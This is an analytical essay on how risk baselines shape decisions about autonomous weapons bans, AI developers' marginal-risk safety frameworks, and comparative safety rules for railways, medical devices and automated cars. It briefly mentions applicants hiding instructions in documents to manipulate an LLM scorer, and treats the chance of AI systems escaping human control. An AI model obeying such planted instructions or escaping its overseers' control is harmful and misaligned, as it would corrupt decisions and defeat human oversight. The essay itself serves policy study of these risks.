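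In either form, the objection applies mainly to weapons whose behaviour nobody can foresee. It gives much less reason to ban a predictable weapon merely because it targets people.

### Bright lines and self-serving estimates

Nagel also gives a reason for absolute rules that a utilitarian could accept. He warns that once officials may weigh an atrocity against freedom, peace or prosperity, they will find enough benefits to ease their consciences. He also mentions that a policy of never going to war might do less harm in the long run than deciding case by case, even if it sometimes led to a worse result. People make much the same argument for bright lines, which are rules that leave no room for judgement in individual cases.

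An army that wants to justify a drone strike by comparison has to estimate how many civilians the drone will kill, how many a bomb would have killed, and whether it would have dropped the bomb. Suppose the drone will kill five and the bomb would have killed four. If the army underestimates the drone's toll by a fifth and overestimates the bomb's by half, it will expect four deaths from the drone and six from the bomb. The worse weapon then looks better, even though neither error is enormous. Outsiders can sometimes check the first estimate by counting the people the drone killed, but they cannot check the second this way because the bombing never took place.

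Whether a ban would do better depends on how often commanders get the comparison wrong. Imagine that an army could use its drones on 100 occasions. On 30 of them, a drone would kill four fewer civilians than the alternative, and on the other 70 it would kill three more.

| How the army decides | Drone strikes that save lives | Drone strikes that cost lives | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judgement | 30 | 0 | 120 |
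| Some wrong approvals | 30 | 20 | 60 |
| A flat ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Many wrong approvals | 30 | 50 | −30 |

Leaving the decision to commanders does better than a ban as long as:

strikes wrongly approved × extra deaths in each < strikes rightly approved × lives saved in each

With these numbers, the two sides are equal at 40 wrong approvals. The argument for a ban would weaken and might fail if the drones became more accurate or if inspectors could check the army's estimates.

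The main objection, and a fair one, is that a ban would forbid the 30 strikes that save lives, a concern Schmitt and Thurnher share. To answer it, supporters of a ban have to show that commanders would not refuse enough of the strikes that cost lives. Pointing to those strikes is not enough, because commanders could in principle refuse only those. An exception for strikes that save lives would not help, because commanders would need the same unreliable estimates to apply it.

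An absolute ban should also make violations easier to detect, though less so for autonomous weapons than for mines. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but a drone that needs an operator's approval to fire may look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other. A ban would help investigators after an attack more than it would help inspectors beforehand. Investigators would still have to establish that the drone had selected a person by itself, but they would not have to estimate how many people a bomb would have killed instead.

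The ICRC adds that states disagree about what existing law requires of autonomous weapons, so specific rules would make the law clearer for soldiers and developers. It also argues that bans work best when adopted before armies start using a weapon, and cites exploding bullets and blinding lasers. It is too late to do this for autonomous weapons in general, but it may still be possible for those that attack people. According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say that armies in a few conflicts have used drones that can strike targets independently, but not yet on a large scale.

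### The ICRC's two bans

The ICRC combines arguments about the act itself with arguments about results. It would ban unpredictable weapons because users who cannot foresee a weapon's effects cannot direct it at a military objective or limit the harm it does. Better engineering could answer this concern, since a weapon that became predictable would no longer fall under the ban.

The ICRC gives two reasons for prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people: a significant risk of violating IHL and "the unacceptability of anti-personnel autonomous weapons from an ethical perspective". If the weapons became more accurate than any soldier, only the ethical reason would remain. The heads of the UN and the ICRC relied on an ethical reason in their joint appeal of August 2026. The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they defined the moral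 red line as "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines", which would include targeting by a drone that never made a mistake.

The ICRC also points out that treaties often protect people more strictly than objects, as the bans on anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers do. These bans are useful precedents for drafting the rule but less useful as reasons for adopting it, since states banned anti-personnel mines largely because the mines can't distinguish a child from a soldier, and a good enough drone could.

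The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons not covered by either ban to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars, and only where no civilians are present. It would also limit how many times each weapon could strike, and require that a person be able to switch it off or, where that is not feasible, that it destroy or disable itself. It acknowledges that states have banned some weapons that soldiers could sometimes use lawfully. So even if Wood is right that the drone strike would be legal today, states could still prohibit it.

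### The positions of states and the Geneva conference

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty whose protocols cover blinding lasers and some uses of mines. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. The treaty's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026.

Most of the states that spoke up before the conference wanted a treaty. In October, a group of 50 states led by Ireland, and including France, Germany and Brazil, called for an expert group to negotiate a draft protocol during 25 days of meetings in 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarises a report in The Guardian. Halfway through the conference, support for binding rules had reached 98 states, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on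 autonomous weapons* by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations that campaigns for a treaty.

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Bot Mutiny reports that the United States largely prefers to let each state set its own controls in line with IHL. This fits the comparative argument in the American paper of 2018, because existing law lets a commander use an autonomous weapon that does less harm than the alternatives, provided the attack is otherwise lawful. Russia argued similarly in a 2019 working paper that highly automated weapons could aim more accurately and so hit civilians by accident less often. The United States and Russia may also have other reasons for their position, since both are developing these weapons and ABC News reports that they want more freedom to do so.

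Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened during the week. Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, so the account is one-sided, though news agencies confirm the outcome. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and suggested that the new text would mainly clarify or codify existing law. The talks were due to end on Friday evening, but at about two the next morning delegates were still considering a mandate to negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to the word "negotiate", and by half past three both had been removed.

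On 21 November, the states agreed to spend two years developing an instrument by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni, expected the work to establish which weapons can be forbidden "according to international humanitarian law" and which can only be regulated.

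That description fits a ban on unpredictable weapons, which the ICRC derives largely from existing law. It fits the ban on targeting people much less well, because the ethical case for that ban does not depend on whether the weapons can comply with IHL. If states only codify the present rules, a drone that could reliably distinguish soldiers from civilians would probably remain lawful.

If states pursued a binding ban on targeting people under this convention, Russia and the United States would have to agree to it. Løvold thinks states that want a ban should now negotiate it elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Russia and the United States could not block a treaty negotiated that way, but they would not have to join it.

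## Marginal risk: how AI developers choose a baseline

AI companies mostly decide for themselves how much risk to accept, though California and the European Union now regulate how they assess it. Many of their decisions depend on marginal risk, which is the risk with the new system minus the risk under a baseline, so a company can change the result by choosing a different baseline. The largest developers use several baselines, sometimes in the same document.

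### Why developers estimate a difference

Nobody has a good way to calculate the probability that an AI model will help cause a catastrophe. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) point out that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little evidence for estimating this probability. Comparing a model with existing tools takes less evidence. A developer can give one group of volunteers the model and another only a search engine, ask both groups to do a harmless version of a dangerous task, and count how many in each succeed.

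But such a trial usually yields a ratio, while marginal risk is a difference. Suppose a model makes a terrorist group 40% more likely to succeed in building a biological weapon. If the group's chance without the model was one in 10,000 a year, the model adds 0.4 in 10,000. If the chance was one in 100, the same model adds 0.4 in 100, a hundred times as much. The developer therefore needs some idea of the absolute risk without AI to know whether the addition is large.

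### Measuring the risk without AI

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, try to supply that figure. They object that company safety frameworks set limits on what a model can do, not on the harm it is likely to cause. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose a scenario, consisting of an attacker, a target and a type of attack.
2. Break the scenario into quantities that someone could estimate.
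3. Estimate each quantity for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
4. Choose benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, that bear on each quantity.
5. Ask experts how each quantity would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
6. Combine the estimates in a computer simulation that draws repeatedly from the range of plausible values.

For a cyberattack, the quantities multiply together:

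yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

As an invented example, suppose that without AI, 10 criminal groups each make 5 attempts a year with a 2% chance of success, and each success costs the victim $20 million. The baseline is one expected success and $20 million of expected damage a year. If AI brings in two more groups, doubles the number of attempts per group and raises the chance of success to 3%, the expected damage is 12 × 10 × 0.03 × $20 million, or $72 million a year. The marginal risk is the difference, $52 million a year. No single change more than doubles the damage, but together they multiply it by 3.6. A test that measured only the chance of success would miss most of the increase.

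The third step is the most reliable, at least for cyberattacks, because researchers can draw on incident reports and historical rates. Murray and colleagues also tested whether their expert reviewers were paying attention. They gave one reviewer twelve probabilities and the reasoning behind them, but had secretly falsified three of the probabilities and their reasoning. The reviewer objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer, in a field with plenty of data.

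The fifth step is much more speculative. Experts have to imagine what criminals could do with a model when the hardest task it can reliably solve is, say, a particular coding problem. Few people know both AI and the relevant kind of crime, so the researchers also tried using language models in place of experts.

Marginal risk is poorly suited to assessing loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or shut down an AI system. Murray and colleagues note that this risk has no real baseline. Without AI the risk is zero, so the marginal risk equals the absolute risk, and subtracting the baseline does not simplify the assessment.

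The best evidence on what AI adds in biology comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 novices worked in a real laboratory on tasks resembling those needed to construct a virus. Some could use large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and the others had only the internet. The core set of tasks was completed by 5.2% of those with LLMs and 6.6% of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

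AI may still have made a difference. Those percentages represent only four or five people in each group, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have hindered the novices somewhat or more than doubled their success rate. The trial used models from mid-2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. A company could cite it as evidence that those older models did not give novices the skills of a virologist, but the trial does not measure what the company's latest model adds.

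### When nobody knows the right answers

AI is also replacing ordinary office work, where nobody knows how often the old process was wrong. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this situation. The name stands for marginal risk assessment without ground truth, which means without the correct answers a tester would normally use to mark a system.

The correct answer may be missing for four reasons. A judge who detains a defendant never learns what that person would have done if released. A company that chooses a supplier may discover only years later that the supplier was dishonest. Asking three experts to each spend five hours on every paper submitted to a conference would take too much of their time. Some organisations could easily check how accurate their staff are but would rather not.

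MARIA therefore compares the two systems without grading either. Testers can measure predictability by repeating or rewording an input and checking whether the output changes. They can measure capability by benchmark scores, speed and how often the system agrees with human staff. They can also set the systems against each other in games, such as trying to persuade each other. One system counts as better only if it does at least as well on every chosen measure and better on at least one. Otherwise the testers call the two incomparable, so that an average doesn't hide a new danger.

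Chen and colleagues tried the method on an organisation that scores applications. Two people read each application, and a third steps in if their scores differ by more than a set amount. The organisation wanted to replace one of the two readers with an LLM. The LLM's scores were stable across ten readings of the same application, though slightly more sensitive to wording than people's scores were. It agreed with the human readers less often than they agreed with each other. It saved time but may have favoured large suppliers, and applicants could try to manipulate it by hiding instructions in their documents.

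These results are useful for deciding what to watch, but they don't show which process makes better decisions, because a reader can be consistently wrong. If the human readers were biased towards large suppliers, an AI that shared the bias would score well and a fairer one would look risky. Chen and colleagues deal with this by assuming that the existing process carries a tolerable level of risk. Their method cannot test this assumption, which is the same one Wood makes about the bomb. They also assume that AI brings no new kind of risk serious enough to overwhelm the existing safeguards. That is a strong assumption about a system that takes instructions from the documents it is judging.

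### Pre-AI and post-AI baselines

A developer of general-purpose models has no single process to compare them with. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two main options. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI, for example one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. Their review of developers' safety policies found that companies did not consistently specify which baseline they meant.

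Suppose experts put the yearly risk of a certain kind of attack at 10 units with the technology of 2023, 30 units with the AI models now on sale, and 33 units if a company releases its new model. The risk after the release would be 23 units above the pre-AI baseline and 3 units above the post-AI baseline. The company could prevent the 3-unit increase by cancelling the release, if nobody else changed their plans. A government deciding whether to intervene would want to know the 23-unit figure, because it measures the risk added by the whole industry.

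Alaga and Chen's main worry is that every model may look safe by the post-AI standard while the total risk becomes unacceptable. The cause is baseline drift, the rise in total risk when each new system is compared with the one before it. If a company allows each release to add up to 10% to the risk of the last, and every release uses the full allowance, then after ten releases:

total risk = starting risk × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ starting risk × 2.6

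Every release passes the test, although the risk has risen by about 160%. A company that instead allowed a total rise of 50% from the starting point would approve the fourth release, at 1.46 times the starting risk, and stop the fifth, at 1.61 times.

A moving baseline also lets a company pass the test by releasing a model in small steps. A model that raised the risk by 21% would fail a test that allows a 10% increase, but the company could release a halfway version first and then the full model. Each release would add 10% to the risk at that point, so both would pass. Small increases also accumulate across companies. If ten companies each add 1% to the industry's total risk every month, the total rises by about 10% a month and more than triples in a year.

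Drift isn't inevitable, since some releases have better safeguards than the models they replace, and defenders can use AI too. But a test that measures only the change in risk from the latest release will not show whether such improvements are keeping up with the risks added over time.

A pre-AI baseline also has disadvantages. It becomes more hypothetical every year, as fewer people remember how to do technical work without AI. It can also lead a company to withhold a model when anyone can already download something equally dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, notes that a fixed historical baseline could handicap a company whose competitors adopt weaker safeguards. Alaga and Chen do not insist on a pre-AI baseline, but they ask developers to specify which baseline they use, to be more open about what contributes to the risk, and to prepare to reduce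 the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

### What the companies' rules allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred to their competitors' models. Several companies use an old baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous and a current one to decide what to do about it.

OpenAI is an example. In OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, a model reaches the second of three danger levels for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. That is a pre-AI baseline. But OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in the version of April 2025, has a clause about rivals. If another developer releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own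 safeguards in that area. It must first "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done, and then meet three conditions:

- it judges that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. The clause in OpenAI's framework is narrower than Fortune's account suggests, because OpenAI would still have to protect its model better than the rival did. A less-noticed passage in the same framework is looser. Whenever OpenAI's safety advisers judge whether safeguards are sufficient, they take into account the "baseline risk from other deployments", and OpenAI does not attach the three conditions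 to that judgement.

The clause may not last. In May, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. But on 18 August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising the framework, after a model called Astra came close to the highest danger level for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become its first model to reach that level. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Other companies with similar rules can now use Astra as their baseline, so how well OpenAI protects it affects more than OpenAI's own customers.

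Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) also uses two baselines. The company defines its danger levels for misuse by the harm a model would add to a world without generative AI. But when deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider what other publicly available models can do and how well their makers protect them. It reasons that if those models are as capable as its own and have few protections, releasing its own probably adds little risk. It does not list rivals' models among the factors for deploying systems that could automate AI research, though it may still match other companies' security when deciding how closely to guard such a system against theft. This distinction makes sense because a terrorist refused by one chatbot can turn to another, whereas a rival's uncontrollable AI does not make Google's safer.

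Meta's February 2025 framework went furthest, setting its thresholds by whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. A model counted as critical only if the scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Under a literal reading, if two companies each released a model capable of guiding the same attack, neither model would be critical, because the other existed. The same difficulty arises when a gunman shoots a man whom a second gunman would have killed a moment later. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

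Microsoft and Amazon gave less detail. Microsoft considered what a model adds to existing tools, including models that anyone can download. Amazon compared its models with publicly available research and tools such as internet search, which might or might not include other AI.

Anthropic has changed its rule the most. In 2023 it allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency and in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. It went further in a complete rewrite in February 2026, which it has revised several times since.

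| Company | Baseline for calling a model dangerous | What rivals' models may change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The tools of 2021, for biological and chemical weapons | How strong its safeguards must be |
| Google DeepMind | A world without generative AI, for misuse | Whether it accepts the remaining misuse risk, and how closely it guards the model |
| Meta, in 2025 | A world without this particular model | Whether the model counts as critical at all |
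| Anthropic | The best AI models of 2023, for new biological and chemical weapons | Whether it goes ahead although the absolute risk is high |

### The developers' defence

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. In the introduction, Anthropic says its previous policy committed it to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whether or not other developers did the same. That somewhat overstates the old commitment, given the exception added in 2024. Anthropic has now dropped the commitment and defends the decision as a response to a collective-action problem, in which everyone could do better by acting together but no one can achieve much alone.

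Anthropic's defence is that society cares about the total risk from AI, which depends on several developers. If one developer paused to build better safeguards while the others kept training and releasing models with weak ones, the dangerous models would still arrive, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The developer that paused would fall behind and lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models and to benefit the public. The world could end up less safe than if that developer had continued. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

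It therefore separates its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry. It will maintain certain protections and publish its plans whatever happens. It recommends that every developer be able to make a strong argument that its models will not contribute to a catastrophe, and it wants outside bodies, and ultimately governments, to judge those arguments. But it does not promise to meet the industry-wide standard if other developers do not.

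Google DeepMind makes the same case more briefly, calling safety a global public good and saying that some protections work only if all the relevant companies adopt them. OpenAI justifies its clause by saying that its own safeguards can prevent only so much risk when a rival is reckless. Companies also have a commercial reason, which their frameworks leave out. Safeguards take time and money, and rivals that skip them can offer the same service more cheaply. OpenAI's new monitoring, for example, takes about 20% in additional computing power, according to Constantin.

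Anthropic has replaced its old commitment with promises of disclosure and, in some cases, a higher level of approval. It promises to publish a risk report every three to six months, to analyse the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to acknowledge when a model's absolute risk is significant, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models. If it decides that the industry-wide risk is high but goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how much the comparison affected the decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve these reports. When a marginal risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of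 trustees with no financial stake in the company, must also approve the report.

This is more transparent than reporting only marginal risk, since readers would also see the absolute figure. It also makes baseline drift easier to notice, because the company cannot simply describe each model as slightly riskier than the last. However, disclosure does not limit the risk. Anthropic may release a model it openly describes as very dangerous if the board and the trust agree. The company also has not defined what counts as a major role.

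The defence is sound within limits. If a rival will release the same capability next month with worse protection, a pause may achieve little beyond sending customers to the rival. But like Glover's scientist, the company has to be right about what others would do. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as one that takes account of the risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems, so much of the argument depends on whether those risks are in fact unavoidable. A small company that nobody watches may be unable to prevent a rival's release. This is less obviously true of an industry leader, whose decision to pause might persuade a government to act, or whose decision to continue might give another company a reason to hurry.

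### What a company must know about its rival

Williams and colleagues object to using competitors' models as the baseline, not to marginal risk in general. They remark that it is hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to relax safety rules because another airline had killed more passengers.

A company that wants to lower its safeguards for this reason must determine that the rival's model has crossed a danger threshold, that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards, and that lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

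It is hard for a company to judge how dangerous even its own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections because it could not yet tell whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. Outsiders have less information, and a rival's published test results may be incomplete or exaggerated. A rival's safeguards are also hard to judge, because companies may keep them secret, partly so that attackers cannot study them, and two companies may prevent the same misuse by quite different methods. Competition encourages a company to overestimate its rival's model and underestimate its rival's safeguards, and both errors make it seem acceptable for the company to relax its own safeguards.

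The third judgement depends on what malicious users would do. Suppose six companies sell similar models. Five block 99% of dangerous requests, and the sixth blocks 60%. If malicious users are spread evenly among the six and don't switch, 7.5% of their requests succeed. The five companies then weaken their safeguards until they block only 61%. Each is still more protective than the sixth, as OpenAI's clause requires, but about 39% of dangerous requests now succeed. If every malicious user had already moved to the sixth company, the success rate would have been 40% both before and after the change, so the stronger safeguards would have made no difference.

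The argument for relaxing safeguards works only if malicious users know which model is least protected and can easily switch to it. Williams and colleagues doubt both conditions, because information about a model's dangerous abilities may not be public, and someone used to a chatbot may not be able to run a downloaded model on their own equipment. They also think two unprotected models are probably more useful to an attacker than one, since each may be good at a different part of the task.

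Some harms do not depend on switching. A chatbot that encourages a suicidal person harms its own users. If removing a protection leads a chatbot to seriously harm one user in 100,000, a company with ten million users that removes it harms 100 people. A second company that does the same, with ten million different users, harms 100 more. The first company's conduct does not reduce the harm from the second, so it is irrelevant as a baseline. The risk of losing control of an AI system also grows with the number of systems. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99², or just under 2%. Williams and colleagues add that escaped systems might make each other more dangerous.

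Even if every company judged its rivals accurately, safety standards could still fall. Williams and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. In the sudden version, one company abandons its safeguards and the others quickly follow to avoid losing business, so the least responsible developer sets the standard for everyone. In the gradual version, several companies each accept a small increase in risk and nobody monitors the total, which is baseline drift across an industry. OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's gives some protection against the sudden version, since two companies that both followed it could not keep undercutting each other. But it doesn't protect against a rival that has no such rule, because OpenAI could weaken its safeguards almost to that rival's level.

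Williams and colleagues conclude that this use of marginal risk should not become accepted practice without much more analysis and public discussion. They seem right about accidents and loss of control, where a rival's recklessness hardly reduces the harm a company does. For misuse, they show that companies lack the evidence they would need. This objection is weaker, because a company could in principle get some of that evidence by testing rivals' public models.

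### Small shares of a large risk

Some critics reject marginal risk altogether because they think it makes the excuse that everyone else is doing it sound respectable. They argue that a laboratory with a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic would not become acceptable because another laboratory was equally careless. They also point out that only about three to ten companies build the most advanced models. If these companies share the risk equally, each is responsible for a tenth to a third of it, and the critics consider even a tenth of a serious chance of human extinction far too much.

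The arithmetic is more complicated when any one company could cause the whole disaster. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and whichever builds it first has only a 10% chance of making it safe. If the first system is safe, it prevents later ones from doing harm. With *n* developers:

chance of catastrophe = 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)

| Developers | Chance that someone builds the system | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
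|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds less than three percentage points, far below a third of the total. This rebuts the claim that each company's marginal risk must be large. But it also makes marginal risk look like a worse basis for decisions, because any of the three companies can truthfully report that it adds only 2.88 points given the other two. Their three reports add up to 8.64 points, while together they have created a risk of more than 89%, so over 80 points are missing from the reports.

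This problem almost disappears when the risks are small and independent. If each of three companies has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the total is 2.97% and each adds about 0.98 points, very close to a third. Marginal figures are therefore least reliable when the danger is greatest. The companies also use similar technology, so if one system is unsafe the others probably are too, and an additional developer adds less risk than the independent calculation suggests. But another developer also intensifies the race and may lead the rest to take more risks, which raises the total risk without appearing in any company's estimate for its own model.

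Courts have faced this kind of missing harm. Williams and colleagues give the example of a miner who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can say that the miner would have fallen ill even without working at that mine. Some legal systems still hold all five owners liable. An AI company that introduced a safeguard and later removed it because a rival had none might be in a worse position than the mine owners, because it could not claim the danger was unforeseeable.

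The extreme numbers in the table also suggest that competition is not the whole problem. A company that believed it had a 72% chance of killing everyone, including its own staff, would presumably want to stop if it could be sure that the others would stop too, but it lacks that assurance. Anthropic makes two promises for this situation in its policy. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model able to automate AI research, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors at that level can make such a case, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay until it can. Both promises depend on knowing what rivals have built and how well they protect it, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often not have enough information to tell whether the promises apply.

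## Using a fixed limit and a comparison together

A developer that measures only marginal risk puts no limit on total risk, but a fixed limit can block a system that would have replaced something worse. Regulators of railways, factories, medical devices and cars have dealt with both problems for decades, and some of their rules combine a limit with a comparison.

### Three rules from railways and factories

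GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("at least as good overall"), turns the comparative argument into a safety rule. France applies it to trains, metros and trams. *Risk Assessment*, a set of university lecture slides by Haugen and Rausand, explains that a new system must offer a level of risk at least as good overall as that of any equivalent existing system. "Overall" means that engineers add up all the risks and ignore who bears them. A new metro would pass if it killed ten fewer passengers but four more track workers each decade than the existing one.

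The rule works only if the existing system is safe enough. In *Is it safe enough?*, a railway conference paper, van Veen (2014) notes that the European Union's method for assessing changes to railways relies on the same premise. The method lets engineers accept a risk on the basis of recognised codes of practice, similarity to an existing system, or a direct estimate of the risk. For direct estimates, it sets a fixed limit, so that if a technical failure could lead straight to a catastrophe, engineers need not reduce its rate below one per billion operating hours. Assuming that the existing system is safe enough is reasonable for western European trains, which seldom have serious accidents, but much less so for unguided artillery.

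Minimum endogenous mortality, a German rule, sets a ceiling on what a new transport system may add. It starts from the rate at which technology of all kinds, including machines, transport and sport, kills people aged 5 to 15, the safest age group in developed countries. Haugen and Rausand give this rate as 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, or 2 in 10,000. A new system may add no more than 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000:

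10⁻⁵ ÷ (2 × 10⁻⁴) = 0.05, a rise of 5%

The fixed limit applies to each system separately, so twenty new systems that each reach it would double the death rate of someone exposed to all of them.

Britain's ALARP rule requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". A risk above an upper limit is unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances, and a risk below a lower limit is broadly acceptable. Between the two limits, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, puts the upper limit for members of the public at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year.

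The test of gross disproportion, which comes from the 1949 court case *Edwards v National Coal Board*, favours safety. Suppose a barrier costs £300,000 and would prevent harm valued at £200,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the barrier, but ALARP would probably require it. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples. Spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees would be grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people obviously would not be.

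Under ALARP, a factory owner can't defend a machine by showing that it is safer than the old one, because the machine is compared with what the owner could reasonably have done. The rule on precautions in attack compares a commander's options in much the same way. HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* adds that companies should compare all their options with the same baseline, which stops them from choosing a baseline that favors the option they prefer.

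The fixed numbers in these rules often began as comparisons. *Human Safety Criteria for Risk-Based Structural Design* (Sykora, Holicky and colleagues, 2018) describes how researchers derived limits for western European railways by assuming that the previous two or three decades had been acceptably safe. Using Italian, Austrian and German accident records, they arrived at a limit of one accident per billion train-kilometres for accidents that kill up to ten people. In a 50-kilometre tunnel with 200 trains a day, that allows one such accident about every 270 years. HSE considers an accident killing 50 or more people intolerable if it is more likely than 1 in 5,000 per year. It based this limit on the risk from the industrial plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, which ministers had judged just tolerable after improvements.

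A limit of this kind is a baseline fixed at one point in time. Any mistake about whether the past risk was acceptable carries over into the limit. But fixing it keeps the standard from drifting, because engineers must judge the next railway by the same number even if railways have become more dangerous since.

### Medical devices and chains of comparison

In the United States, many medical devices reach patients through a comparison without a fixed limit. Under a 1976 law, a manufacturer can get a device cleared by showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use. If their technological characteristics differ, the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and that the differences raise no new kinds of safety question.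 The manufacturer usually doesn't need a clinical trial.

The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device, in a chain going back to devices sold before 1976, which nobody had to prove safe. The US Supreme Court observed in 1996 that the process tested equivalence, not safety. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, which the FDA had asked for advice, concluded that the process could not be made into a reliable test of safety and effectiveness, and recommended replacing it.

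The best-known failure is the ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball in a metal socket. Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced its ancestry in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2013 and found 95 earlier devices spanning more than five decades. Surgeons had abandoned some of the early metal hips among them because they failed too often. The ASR XL also combined features from different earlier devices, so comparing it with each one could not show how the combination would perform. Its manufacturer, DePuy, recalled it in 2010, after British records showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years.

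The evidence that the system is failing goes beyond one bad hip implant. Kadakia and colleagues reported in *JAMA* in 2023 that devices whose predicates had undergone the most serious class of recall were about six times as likely to have such a recall themselves. Part of this difference may exist because some kinds of device are more dangerous than others. Still, the law lets manufacturers use many recalled devices as predicates, which is hard to defend if the predicate is meant to substitute for evidence of safety.

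### Automated cars and human drivers

Regulators usually compare automated cars with human drivers. In 2017 a German government ethics commission said states should license automated driving only if it promised to cause less harm than human drivers do. Engineers call this a positive risk balance, which *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) describes as statistically better performance than human driving.

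The best evidence comes from Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Kusano and colleagues, who work for the company, compared 56.7 million miles of its driving, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had about 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. In the company's figures up to September 2025, which cover 127 million miles, the reduction in serious crashes was about 90%. The human baseline would have to be very unfair to explain differences this large.

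Much less is known about deaths alone, because they are rare. Americans die on the roads at a rate of about 1.2 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse, a company would need this many miles without a single death:

−ln(0.05) ÷ (1.2 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 250 million miles

The company would need many more miles if its cars had any fatal crashes. It is also unclear whether the old miles still count after a software update.

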